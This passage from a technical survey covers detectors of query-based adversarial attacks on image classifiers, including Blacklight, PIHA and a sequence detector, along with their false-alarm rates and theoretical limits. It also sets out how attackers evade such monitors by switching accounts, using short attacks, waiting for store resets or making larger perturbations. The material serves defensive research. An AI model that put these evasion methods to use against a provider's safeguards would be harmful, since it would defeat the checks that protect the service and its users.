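| HopSkipJump | labels | a chosen one | 1,063 | 21 |

These totals include one extra account and about 50 queries that the attacker used to learn how the defence worked. Some of the attacks had an easier task than in 2019: NES now had score access, and the Boundary Attack could produce any wrong label. But HopSkipJump needed only 21 accounts even though it had label-only access and had to produce a chosen label, as in the 2019 tests. Its distance measure was different from the one used in 2019. If accounts cost $5 each, 6,377 would cost about $32,000, 21 would cost $105, and two would cost $10.

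Feng and colleagues conclude that fake accounts leave the detector "trivially broken". This conclusion is fair for attacks that need two or three accounts, unless the provider checks new customers very carefully. It is less convincing for attacks that still need hundreds of accounts.

Adversarial reprogramming is one such attack. The attacker makes someone else's model do a different job, and so gets free use of the provider's computers. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an attacker takes a model trained to recognise everyday objects and uses it to sort pictures of skin lesions. The attacker places each medical picture inside a computed frame and translates the model's answers, so that "goldfish" or "tiger shark", for instance, stands for one type of lesion. The same frame has to work for every picture, and finding it through an API takes many similar queries.

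Zheng and colleagues tested the 2019 design against this attack, with k still at 50. They trained new encoders for larger photographs, treating a pair as similar if both photographs showed the same kind of object. Chen and colleagues had treated only edited copies of the same picture as similar.

The attacks sent between 43,680 and 134,400 queries and caused between 779 and 2,266 detections, 83% to 97% of the maximum possible. When the attacker first prepared the frame on a surrogate model and then refined it on the target, detections fell to between 73 and 461. Adding random noise to the pictures also made the queries harder to detect, but even the smallest amount reduced the reprogrammed model's accuracy from nearly 80% to about 20%.

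A detector that needed fewer queries before its first flag would also force attackers to switch accounts more often. *AdvQDet* (2024) also uses a learned encoder, but starts from CLIP, a much larger model trained to match images with captions. The encoder is trained with contrastive losses, as in 2019, and is also trained to handle attackers who try to evade it. In tests on five datasets and seven attacks, it detected an average of 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. If a detector that stores each account's queries separately flagged every fifth query, SurFree's 146 queries would use up about 29 accounts instead of 3.

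The provider could also put all customers' queries into one store, so that changing accounts would no longer help an attacker. With the 2019 detector, this is too slow for a busy service, because the time needed to check each query grows in proportion to the size of the store. Li and colleagues stored one million CIFAR-10 queries and measured a delay of 12 seconds for each new query, while the classifier itself took about 50 milliseconds. At 12 seconds each, a server checking one query at a time could handle 7,200 a day, whereas they cite a figure of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation.

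## Matching fingerprints across all accounts

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues published in 2022, keeps one query store for all customers. It avoids the 12-second delay by looking for exact matches between small pieces of images instead of measuring distances between whole images. When it flags a query, the provider refuses to answer that query but leaves the account open.

A computer can find exact matches quickly with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, so the computer can store each query under its hash and look it up directly later. Hashing a whole image wouldn't catch an attacker, though, because changing one pixel by one brightness level produces a completely different hash.

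Perceptual hashes, which are common in software that finds copies of known pictures, have the opposite problem. They tolerate so much editing that they also match benign images that look similar. When Li and colleagues tested one called dhash, it wrongly flagged over 10% of Flickr photographs and 67% of frames from ordinary videos. Blacklight instead rounds the pixel values, hashes many short pieces of each image and counts how many pieces two images share.

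### From an image to a fingerprint

For each new image, Blacklight works through six steps:

1. It adds a secret random number, the salt, to each pixel value and rounds the result coarsely.
2. It writes the rounded values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time.
3. It hashes the contents of each window together with a second secret salt.
4. It keeps the S = 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
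5. It looks up these hashes in a table that covers all accounts.
6. If more than T = 25 of them match a single earlier query, it flags the new one. Otherwise the classifier receives the original, unrounded image.

The rounding in the first step follows the formula

rounded value = ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / q⌋

where x is the pixel value, s is the salt for that position, and q is the rounding step, normally 50. "Mod 255" means that values above 255 start again from the bottom, so 260 becomes 5. A pixel value of 120 with a salt of 90 gives 210, and 210 / 50 rounds down to 4. A pixel value of 121 also gives 4, so the detector ignores that change.

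A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a 20-value window produces 3,053 hashes, one for each position. The window covers 50 values for ImageNet photographs, which are much larger. It also covers 50 for handwritten digits, because their black backgrounds contain long runs of identical pixels.

Choosing the highest hashes ensures the detector picks the same pieces from two similar images. If it picked 50 at random each time, even two identical images would have only about one hash in common. An attacker can't tell which pieces will be in the fingerprint, because that depends on the secret salt.

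### A nine-number example

Li and colleagues illustrate the sliding window with an image of nine numbers: 4 8 2 0 7 7 1 5 5. Suppose the rounding step is 3, each window covers three numbers, a fingerprint has four hashes, and the detector flags a query if more than two match. The example omits the salt for brevity.

Dividing each number by 3 and rounding down gives 1 2 0 0 2 2 0 1 1. This row has seven windows, shown here with made-up hashes:

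| Window | 1 2 0 | 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 | 0 2 2 | 2 2 0 | 2 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 61 | 18 | 94 | 37 | 72 | 45 | 83 |

The four highest hashes are 94, 83, 72 and 61, so those are the fingerprint.

An attacker now sends 5 7 1 1 8 6 0 4 5, which changes eight of the nine numbers by 1. Every number still rounds to the same value, so the fingerprint is identical and the detector flags the query.

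Suppose the attacker instead sends the original image with the last number raised from 5 to 6. That number now rounds to 2, which changes the last window, and its hash becomes, say, 29. The new fingerprint is 94, 72, 61 and 45. Three of the four hashes match, so the detector flags this query too.

Raising the fifth number from 7 to 9 has a larger effect because three windows contain it. If their new hashes are 12, 56 and 70, the fingerprint becomes 83, 70, 61 and 56. Only two hashes match, so the detector doesn't flag the query. A single number can have this effect only because the example is so small. In a CIFAR-10 image, changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes.

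### How similar two queries must be

Rounding hides a small change unless the pixel value was close to a boundary between two rounded values. With a step of 50, there are six boundaries across the 255 possible values, so a change of one brightness level crosses a boundary about 2.4% of the time. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by one level, a window of 20 values stays the same after rounding with probability 0.976²⁰, or about 62%, so the two fingerprints usually match. If every value changes by five levels, only about 8% of the windows stay the same, and the fingerprints don't match.

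In the tests below, an adversarial example could differ from the original image by about 13 levels. Blacklight might not match those two images, but it can still catch the attack because the intermediate images resemble one another.

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues worked out how the chance of a match depends on the number of hashes that differ. If D of an image's N hashes change, the probability that the detector flags the pair is at most

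Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over every k above T

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the chance that more than 25 of 50 hashes picked at random from the full set are unchanged. For a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is 99.8% when 30% of the hashes change, 44% when half change and less than 0.1% when 70% change. The measured values came close to these limits.

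The detector therefore switches sharply from matching to not matching. Most unrelated images are far past the point where it switches, and with T at 25, Li and colleagues measured false positive rates below 0.1% per query on all four of their test collections.

### Why a larger store doesn't slow the search

Comparing a new fingerprint with every stored one would take longer as the store grew, so Blacklight uses a table that lists, under each hash, the earlier queries whose fingerprints contain it. The detector looks up the new query's 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears.

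In the nine-number example, the image with the changed last number has the hashes 94, 72, 61 and 45. The entries for 94, 72 and 61 each list the original image, and the entry for 45 is empty. The original image therefore appears three times, above the threshold of two.

Each query takes 50 lookups, whether the store contains a thousand fingerprints or a million. The lists are usually short because unrelated images rarely share hashes. Li and colleagues describe the constant time as an average and leave the most efficient version of the search to future work. A long attack would make some lists longer, since its near-identical queries would all appear under the same hashes.

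Checking a CIFAR-10 query took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a million fingerprints stored, compared with 12 seconds for the 2019 detector on the same machine. At 8 milliseconds, the computer could check about 10.8 million small images a day.

Larger images take longer because they contain more windows, and hashing the windows accounts for 99% of the running time. A version that used a graphics card took 0.4 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 20 milliseconds for an ImageNet photograph. At 20 milliseconds per image, checking Facebook's 300 million images a day would require about 70 graphics cards.

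The fingerprints take up little storage. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a fingerprint of 50 hashes is 1.6 kilobytes, about three times the size of an encoding in the 2019 detector. Fingerprints for a day of Facebook's images would take up about 480 gigabytes. The provider empties the store every day or two so it doesn't grow indefinitely.

### Tests against eight attacks

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran eight attacks on each classifier, 500 times each on ImageNet and 1,000 times each on the others, for a total of 28,000 runs. Each run tried to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. The permitted change to the image was 5% of the pixel range, or 10% for some attacks on digits. Runs that hadn't succeeded after 100,000 queries were stopped.

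Blacklight detected every run. When the provider rejected the flagged queries, none of the attacks succeeded. The table gives the range across the four classifiers.

| Attack | Answers returned | Success without Blacklight | Average queries to first detection | Detection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 45–100% | 2 | 98.3–99.5% |
| NES | labels | 1–89% | 2–3 | 98.0–99.0% |
| ECO | scores | 43–93% | 2 | 99.4–100% |
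| HopSkipJump | labels | 59–100% | 5–7 | 97.1–98.7% |
| QEBA | labels | 92–100% | 6–8 | 96.9–99.5% |
| SurFree | labels | 84–100% | 7–8 | 96.8–98.3% |
| Policy-Driven | labels | 74–100% | 5–8 | 97.3–99.1% |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 21–95% | 18–42 | 64.2–95.1% |

Label-only NES succeeded in only 1% of runs against the undefended digit classifier, so reducing that to zero is weak evidence that the defense works. The results for HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and Policy-Driven are better evidence because those attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time against the undefended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers.

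Rejecting queries worked much better than closing accounts because Blacklight flagged more than 96% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, so the attacker got too few answers to make progress. The 2019 detector flagged about 2%.

The Boundary Attack starts far from the original image, so its early queries are less alike, and coverage was only about 64% on digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues raised the limit to a million queries, Blacklight let 24% to 30% of them through on these tasks. The attack still failed, probably because Blacklight rejected the small steps it needs near the end.

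They also tested Sparse-RS, an attack that looks for a small patch that causes errors when pasted onto many different images. Blacklight detected every run, after 8 to 14 queries on average, and again none succeeded.

### A trial with text

Li and colleagues adapted the detector to text by adding a step that replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers representing the word's meaning, and joins the lists into one row. The detector then rounds the numbers, slides a window along the row and hashes each window, as it does for images. Text produces shorter rows than images, so the text version uses a shorter window and a smaller fingerprint.

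The test ran three attacks against a classifier of IMDB film reviews. Each attack changes a review's wording until the classifier gets it wrong. Without Blacklight, the attacks succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs and needed 537 to 4,642 queries on average. Blacklight stopped every attack. It detected each run at the second query on average, flagged at least 99.7% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.49% of benign ones.

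These attacks are a favourable case for Blacklight because they leave much of the text unchanged between queries, so most windows stay the same. The trial doesn't show how the detector would handle an attacker who rewrote the whole review each time.

### Attackers who know about Blacklight

The robustness tests used five of the eight attacks: both versions of NES, ECO, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack.

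Li and colleagues tried disguising the queries by adding random noise, or by shifting, rotating and enlarging them slightly, but Blacklight still detected every run that would have succeeded without a defence. The disguises often ruined the attack as well. Even very faint noise reduced ECO's success rate from 85% to zero. Larger steps between queries didn't prevent detection either, and they stopped NES from working at all.

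Attackers who worked out the detector's settings succeeded in up to 25% of runs when the pixels had no secret salt. None succeeded once the salt was added, even when Li and colleagues told them the window length and rounding step. They could still get queries past the detector, but only by distorting the images so much that the answers were useless.

Blacklight did worse when the attacker could make larger changes to the image. The next table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for the two attacks that began to escape detection. The permitted change is the typical change per pixel value, as a share of the full range.

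| Permitted change | Boundary Attack, T = 25 | Boundary Attack, T = 15 | HopSkipJump, T = 25 | HopSkipJump, T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 75% | 100% | 55% | 80% |
| 20% | 40% | 95% | 40% | 40% |

Lowering T from 25 to 15 restored most of the detection rate for the Boundary Attack but didn't help against HopSkipJump at the largest change. It also raised the share of honest queries wrongly rejected from 0.0% to 0.74%. Each percentage in the table comes from only 20 runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

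A change of 20% is about 51 brightness levels, and Li and colleagues point out that some pairs of unrelated images are closer together than that. They consider such large changes unrealistic, which is reasonable if the altered image also has to fool a person. But someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter may not mind visible damage.

Shorter attacks are a more serious problem. To imitate them, Li and colleagues kept only some of the queries from each long run. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected 89% of Boundary Attack runs and all runs of the other four attacks. With 10 left, it detected between 31% and 100% of runs, depending on the attack. Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could learn the exact gradient from a single query. Blacklight detected all runs of one such attack, which took about six queries, and 81% of runs of another, which took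 about three.

Queries picked from a long run are only a rough substitute for an attack designed to be short. Liu and colleagues adapted one such attack to Blacklight, which never flagged it.

An attacker can also wait for the provider to empty the store. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the attacker stopped after each rejection and continued after the next reset. HopSkipJump, the fastest attack, needed 1,092 resets for 1,121 queries, or about three years if the provider resets the store daily. This protection delays short attacks much less. At roughly one query a day, an attack of 39 queries, the median in Liu and colleagues' main test, would take less than six weeks.

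### PIHA and a different idea of similarity

Choi, Shin and Choi (2023), in *PIHA*, proposed another detector with one store for all accounts. It also rejects queries that are too similar to an earlier one, but it uses a perceptual hash designed for this purpose. Hooda and colleagues describe the version they tested in four steps:

1. It blurs the image slightly, which removes fine noise.
2. It keeps only the hue of each pixel, such as red or green, and discards how bright and how strong the colour is.
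3. It adds up the hue values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels.
4. It compares each block with its neighbours and records the results as ones and zeros.

The last step uses local binary patterns, a standard method. Suppose a block has a total of 50 and its eight neighbours have totals of 52, 47, 60, 50, 41, 55, 49 and 70. Writing 1 for each neighbour whose total is at least 50 and 0 for the others gives 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1. The pattern stays the same if all nine totals rise by 3, but one digit changes if only the 49 rises to 51.

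PIHA compares two patterns by counting the positions at which they differ (the Hamming distance) and looks for the earlier query with the smallest count. A slightly different image gets a slightly different hash. In Blacklight, any change that remains after rounding gives a window an entirely new hash, and two images are similar only if enough windows match exactly.

The two detectors can therefore give different results. Noticeably brightening an image without changing its hues would alter many of Blacklight's windows but leave PIHA's pattern almost unchanged. But a detector that uses only hue has little to compare in black-and-white pictures such as X-rays. Feng and colleagues note that PIHA can also use a different colour format, which separates brightness from colour.

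Hooda and colleagues compared the two detectors by adding random noise to images and checking whether each detector still matched the noisy copies to the originals. On small images, PIHA matched more of the copies at the same false positive rate. On ImageNet, both did worse once the typical noise exceeded 1% of the pixel range. PIHA took more computation, so the researchers measured its false positives on 100,000 ImageNet photographs instead of a million.

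According to Lee and colleagues, both hashes are fast approximations of a slower comparison that would recognise a moved or cropped image. Two images can be similar by the slower measure but have different hashes, and Lee and colleagues' attack used this to get past Blacklight. Another weakness of both detectors is that they compare a new query with one earlier query at a time and ignore the pattern of the whole sequence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack that adjusts to the detector's rejections succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA.

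## False alarms and the limit they place on detection

Blacklight and PIHA treat similarity between queries as a sign of an attack, but honest customers also send similar images. Papers on stateful detection often report a false positive rate of about 0.1% per query and call it low. Chen, Carlini and Wagner, for example, set the threshold of their 2019 detector to flag 0.1% of a shuffled image collection. Whether this rate is low enough depends on the images used to measure it, how many queries the service receives and how rare attacks are.

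### Blacklight's tests on ordinary images

Li and colleagues sent Blacklight several collections of harmless images, one image at a time, and counted how many it flagged.

| Benign images | Number of images | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard test collections | 10,000 to 50,000 each | under 0.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000,000 | 0.37% |
| Flickr photographs for 20 keywords | 80,000 per keyword | 0.37% on average |
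| Frames from YouTube videos | 553,910 | 1.74% |

Li and colleagues reused the standard datasets from their attack tests. In the test with a million ImageNet photographs, they turned off the query store's regular clearing, so the detector compared the last photograph with all 999,999 earlier ones.

The false positive rate for ImageNet was at least 3.7 times higher with a million images than with the standard collection of 50,000. Each new image has more chances to match when more images are stored. If every pair of images had the same small chance of matching, the rate would grow in proportion to the number of images and reach about 3.7% at ten million. This estimate is rough because near-copies tend to come in groups, but a rate measured on a million images can't be applied directly to a service that receives hundreds of millions between resets.

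The false-alarm rate also depends on what the images show. Li and colleagues searched Flickr for the names of 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Blacklight flagged 0.03% of the images for "fly" (about 24) and 1.01% of those for "snail" (about 800). A customer who sends only one kind of image could therefore have a rate far above or below the average.

The video frames came from a collection of celebrity videos made for face recognition research. Their false alarm rate of 1.74% is almost five times the Flickr average. The rate can be much higher for surveillance footage. Lee and colleagues found that Blacklight's default settings flagged nearly every sequence of successive camera stills.

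### Customers who send the same file twice

Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates before testing the Flickr photographs and video frames. They removed about 1,036 of the 80,000 photographs for an average keyword and 3,298 for "toaster". They also removed 33,227 of the 587,137 video frames.

An exact copy has the same fingerprint as the original, so Blacklight always flags it if the original is still in the store. Leaving the duplicates in would have raised the average false alarm rate from 0.37% to about 1.7% for Flickr and from 1.74% to about 7.3% for the video frames.

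Real users often send copies. An app may resend a photograph after losing its connection, and thousands of people may post the same joke. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) analysed images posted between July 2016 and July 2017. The 114.5 million images from Twitter had 74.2 million different perceptual hashes, so about 35% repeated the hash of another image. On Reddit, the share was about 25%.

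Blacklight would not have flagged all of these images. Perceptual hashes tolerate more editing than Blacklight's fingerprints do. Blacklight also clears its store every day or two, while these images span 13 months. But the Twitter images came from a 1% sample of tweets, which would have missed most copies.

Raising the threshold doesn't prevent false alarms on exact duplicates. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that if some share of benign items gets the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything must flag at least that share. Blacklight's score is the number of matching hashes, and an exact copy gets the maximum of 50. With the duplicates left in, even the strictest usable threshold would have flagged about 1.3% of the Flickr photographs.

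A provider could instead exempt exact copies, because an attacker learns nothing by resending an image if the model always gives the same answer to it. Li and colleagues' lower figures would then apply to exact copies. But the exemption wouldn't cover a photograph that an app had resized or recompressed, because its pixel values would differ slightly.

### What 0.1% means on a busy service

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that received 300 million benign images a day, Facebook's daily total in 2012, would raise 300,000 false alarms a day. Checking each one for a minute would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people.

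Suppose that one query in 100,000 belongs to an attack and that the detector flags 97% of attack queries, which is close to Blacklight's coverage of several attacks. If the service received 3,000 attack queries a day, the detector would flag 2,910 of them and almost 300,000 benign queries, so only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem:

share of alarms that are real = pC / [pC + (1 − p)F]

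Here p is the share of queries that belong to attacks, C is the detection coverage, and F is the false positive rate per query. Raising C from 97% to 100% would add only 90 correct alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be real, F would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundredth of its original value.

The result depends heavily on p, and one in 100,000 is only an illustration. If one query in 1,000 belonged to an attack, about half of the alarms would be real even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The value of p varies between services and over time, and a single long attack can raise it considerably on a small service.

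Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. The network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from two break-ins. If the software flags all 20 but also wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, only about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson predicts that at that rate "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

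*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same effect in detectors that look for attacks on AI agents. One detector scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case about 88% of the time. But when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every real one. If only 0.1% were attacks, about 0.4% of its alerts would be real. The type of harmless case affected the results as much as the rarity of attacks did. Blacklight's false positive rate similarly varied between flies, snails and video frames.

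The share of real alarms in a laboratory test can therefore be misleading. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that test designers choose how many attacks to include, and usually include far more than a real service would see. If half of the queries in a test were attacks, 99.9% of the alarms from a detector with 97% coverage and a 0.1% false positive rate would be real, compared with about 1% in the Facebook example.

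### From queries to accounts

A false positive rate that looks small per query can affect most accounts. If each query has a chance F of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, an honest account that sends n queries has a chance of

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

of causing at least one. With F at 0.1% and n at 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A provider that closed accounts after one alarm would lose most customers of this size.

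The next table applies the rates from Blacklight's tests, and the much lower rate of one in 100,000, to the Facebook example. It assumes 300 million queries a day, one attack query in every 100,000 and coverage of 97%. The last column is for honest accounts that send 1,000 independent queries each.

| False positive rate per query | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Honest accounts flagged at least once |
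|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3,000 | 49% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.37% | 1.1 million | 0.3% | 98% |
| 1.74% | 5.2 million | 0.06% | nearly all |

In practice, false alarms cluster among certain customers rather than occurring independently. A customer with a security camera might cause thousands, while one who sends varied holiday photographs causes none. At the same average rate, false alarms therefore affect fewer customers than the last column suggests, but affect those customers much more often.

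The provider could wait for several alarms before acting. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.1% of queries, an honest account that sent 1,000 queries would have about a 0.4% chance of reaching five alarms and about a one in ten million chance of reaching ten. An attack from a single account would soon reach ten, because Blacklight flags most of its queries. But waiting would not protect the customer with the camera, and an attacker could stay below the limit by spreading queries over many accounts.

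Blacklight also identifies the earlier query that each new one matches, so the provider could count alarms per image instead of per account. An attacker could then no longer avoid the limit by changing accounts. But a popular picture would trigger many alarms because different people would post slightly different versions of it.

Some detectors classify traffic in whole batches, so their false alarm rates are per batch and not directly comparable with these.

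### Why fewer false alarms mean fewer detections

The provider can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but the detector will then miss more attack queries. Li and colleagues saw this when they varied Blacklight's settings. Rounding pixel values more coarsely increased coverage until the rounding step reached about 50. As the step approached 100, the false positive rate rose above 0.1%. Longer windows reduced both false alarms and coverage. Fingerprints of fewer than 20 hashes caused noticeably more false alarms.

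Hooda and colleagues studied this trade-off mathematically. They started with a simplified detector that rounds each of an image's d numbers to the nearest whole number. Values that round to the same whole number fall in the same bin, and each bin is 1 wide. The detector flags a query only if all d rounded numbers match those of an earlier query.

The model favors the defender because it assumes that ordinary images are well spread out, each normally with its own set of bins. The attacker takes an ordinary image and changes every number in it by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation β. If one bin covers 50 brightness levels, as in Blacklight, a β of 0.1 means a typical change of 5 levels.

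The limit on detection follows in four steps:

1. A number at the centre of its bin stays there if it changes by less than 0.5. The probability is 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, where Φ(z) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z.
2. The probability that all d numbers stay in their bins is [2Φ(0.5/β) − 1]ᵈ.
3. The altered image escapes if any number leaves its bin, which has probability 1 − [2Φ(0.5/β) − 1]ᵈ.
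4. Images at the centre of their bins are the hardest to move out, so other images in the same bins escape at least as often. An ordinary image lies in its own bins with probability 1 − F.

The share of the attacker's queries that the detector matches to the original is therefore at most

1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ](1 − F)

The theorem Hooda and colleagues published gives a weaker limit because it uses the probability that every number leaves its bin, (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ, instead of the probability that at least one does. For an image with three numbers and β = 0.25, the chance that at least one leaves its bin is about 13%, but the chance that all three do is about 0.01%. The published limit is correct, but for images with thousands of numbers it is so close to 100% that it rules out almost nothing.

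The stronger limit falls very quickly as β grows. These are the values for a CIFAR-10 image, with d at 3,072 and F at 0.1%:

| β | Typical change if bins are 50 levels wide | Chance that one number stays in its bin | Most queries the detector can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 levels | 99.99994% | 99.8% |
| 0.12 | 6 levels | 99.997% | 91% |
| 0.13 | 6.5 levels | 99.988% | 69% |
| 0.15 | 7.5 levels | 99.914% | 7% |
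| 0.20 | 10 levels | 98.758% | 0.1% |

At a β of 0.15, each number has less than a one in 1,000 chance of leaving its bin. But an image has 3,072 numbers, so on average between two and three of them leave, and one is enough for the query to escape detection.

Accepting more false alarms hardly helps if the bins stay the same. At a β of 0.15, raising F from 0.1% to 1% lifts the limit only from 7.2% to 8.1%. Wider bins help much more. If the attacker's typical change is 7.5 levels and the defender widens the bins from 50 to 75 levels, β falls from 0.15 to 0.1 and the limit returns to 99.8%. However, wider bins also cause more pairs of different ordinary images to round to the same values.

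The formula gives an upper limit, and a real detector may do much worse. Blacklight needs only about half of its hashes to match, so it is more tolerant than the model. But real pixel values can lie anywhere in their bins, including near the edge. With a typical change of 5 levels, about 9% of pixel values would move to another bin, and only about 14% of Blacklight's 20-value windows would stay the same. The two fingerprints would almost never match, although the model's limit is 99.8%.

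A detector with a low limit on its detection rate can still flag most attacks at least once. Hooda and colleagues' "detection rate" is a share of queries, so it is closer to detection coverage. If the detector matched 7% of an attack's queries independently, it would flag at least one of the first 50 about 97% of the time. A provider that closed the account at the first flag would interrupt most attacks, but one that only rejected flagged queries would still answer 93% of the queries. A real detector also has more chances to find a match, because it compares each query with all earlier ones, not just the original image.

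### A limit for detectors that measure distance

Hooda and colleagues also derived a limit for detectors that turn each image into a list of features and flag it if its features are within τ of those of an earlier image. They assume that the distance between two images' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images. If K_L is 0.5 and K_U is 2, for example, images that are 3 apart have features between 1.5 and 6 apart.

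The detector can flag an altered image only if the alteration is no larger than τ/K_L, so the defender wants a large τ. But the false positive rate limits τ, because two ordinary images less than τ/K_U apart always match. Let A be the average distance between ordinary images. By Markov's inequality, at most a share K_U·A/τ of ordinary pairs are at least τ/K_U apart. The rest match, so the false positive rate F is at least 1 − K_U·A/τ, and τ can be at most K_U·A/(1 − F).

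Together, these steps show that the share of altered images the detector can match is at most the probability that

size of the alteration ≤ (K_U/K_L) · A/(1 − F)

F is now the chance that two ordinary images match. The chance that a new image matches at least one of a million stored images can be far higher.

This limit is too loose to be useful for small changes. F appears only in the factor 1/(1 − F), so lowering it from 1% to 0.001% reduces the largest detectable alteration by only about 1%. Markov's inequality uses only the average distance, so it allows thresholds at which a large share of ordinary pairs would match in practice.

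Suppose that ordinary CIFAR-10 images are 15 apart on average, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and that K_L equals K_U. A random change with a standard deviation of β per value moves an image by about 55β, so the limit stays near 100% until β reaches about 0.27, or 69 brightness levels. Ilyas and colleagues used a β of 0.001 in their tests of NES.

### Tests on a million images

The noise tests that Hooda and colleagues used to compare Blacklight and PIHA also show the trade-off. The images came from ImageNet and from TinyImages, of which CIFAR-10 is a small subset. The researchers measured false positive rates on up to a million images from each collection, and detection rates on noisy copies of 100 images.

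For every detector, collection and noise level, a threshold that matched more of the noisy copies also caused more false alarms. With stronger noise, the detectors could match the same share of copies only at a higher false positive rate.

Blacklight did worse on ImageNet once the noise exceeded 1% of the pixel range, probably in part because it uses longer windows there. Noise of 1% is about 2.5 brightness levels and would leave about 37% of 20-value windows unchanged, but only about 9% of 50-value windows.

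The experiments used a million images, enough to measure very low false positive rates. The detection rates are much less precise because they come from only 100 images, each of which counts for one percentage point. The experiments also used random noise as a substitute for an actual attack.

Hooda and colleagues then tested one prediction of the general limit, that a larger ratio K_U/K_L leaves room for better detection. Neither detector strictly meets the assumption behind the formula, so the researchers estimated the spread of ratios from 10,000 pairs of original and noisy images. PIHA had the wider spread and detected more noisy copies. This result supports the theory only weakly, because the comparison involved just two detectors and a higher limit doesn't by itself make a detector better.

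### What wider spacing costs the attacker

An attacker can exploit the trade-off by spacing queries more widely, but Hooda and colleagues found that the gradient estimates then get worse. For the two-sided finite difference, Berahas and colleagues prove that the error of the whole gradient is at most

√n · (Mσ²/6 + ε/σ)

Here n is the number of values in the image, σ is the spacing between test points, ε is the largest error in the API's answers, and M is a limit on how quickly the curvature of the model's output changes. The first term in the brackets grows with the square of the spacing, while the second shrinks as the spacing grows because errors in the answers matter less when the points are farther apart.

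Suppose the API rounds its scores to three decimals, so ε is 0.0005, and M is 3. With a spacing of 0.1, both terms are 0.005 and the total error is 0.01. Tripling the spacing to 0.3 raises the total to about 0.047. Reducing it to 0.03 also raises the total, to about 0.017, because rounding errors then account for most of the error.

For HopSkipJump, the limit that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove also worsens with the square of the spacing. If it guarantees a cosine of 0.99 between the estimated and true gradient directions at one spacing, it guarantees 0.96 at twice that spacing, 0.91 at three times, and nothing useful at ten times. These are worst-case figures, so an actual attack may do better.

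Li and colleagues' tests with noisy queries suggest roughly how much inaccuracy an attack can tolerate. The table shows how often attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier would have succeeded without Blacklight at each noise level, given as a standard deviation and expressed as a share of the pixel range.

| Attack | 0.01% noise | 0.05% noise | 0.5% noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 85% | 80% | 15% | 0% |
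| HopSkipJump | 95% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 90% | 90% | 85% | 0% |

These attacks failed with less noise than they needed to evade Blacklight. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and adding noise to finished queries is not the same as spacing the queries more widely when generating them. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't estimate gradients, was much less sensitive to moderate noise than the two attacks that do. The short attack that Liu and colleagues used to evade Blacklight doesn't estimate gradients either.

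## Using the order of queries and the model's answers

A security camera and an attacker can both send hundreds of nearly identical images, and a detector that only compares images can't tell them apart. But the attacker chooses new images based on the model's earlier answers, while the camera sends images of whatever is in front of it. Several newer detectors look for signs of this difference in the model's scores, the order of the queries, or how the queries relate to one another.

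### Collecting similar queries into sequences

The detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 works in two phases. A matching phase collects similar queries into sequences, and a score test then checks whether the model's answers in each sequence are correlated over time. The matching phase is a looser version of Blacklight's fingerprinting, with five steps:

1. It adds a secret salt to every pixel value, divides by 80 and rounds down. It then raises a few of the results by one at random.
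2. It picks short windows of these rounded values at random: 45 windows of 20 values for CIFAR-10, or 75 windows of 50 values for ImageNet.
3. It counts how many windows match those of earlier queries. The image counts as similar if there are more than 33 matches for CIFAR-10, or more than 7 for ImageNet.
4. It compares a similar image with each sequence collected so far to decide where the image belongs.
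5. It passes a sequence to the score test once the sequence contains at least 15 queries.

The chance that a value rises by one in the first step is

(1/w) · (remainder after dividing by 80) / 80

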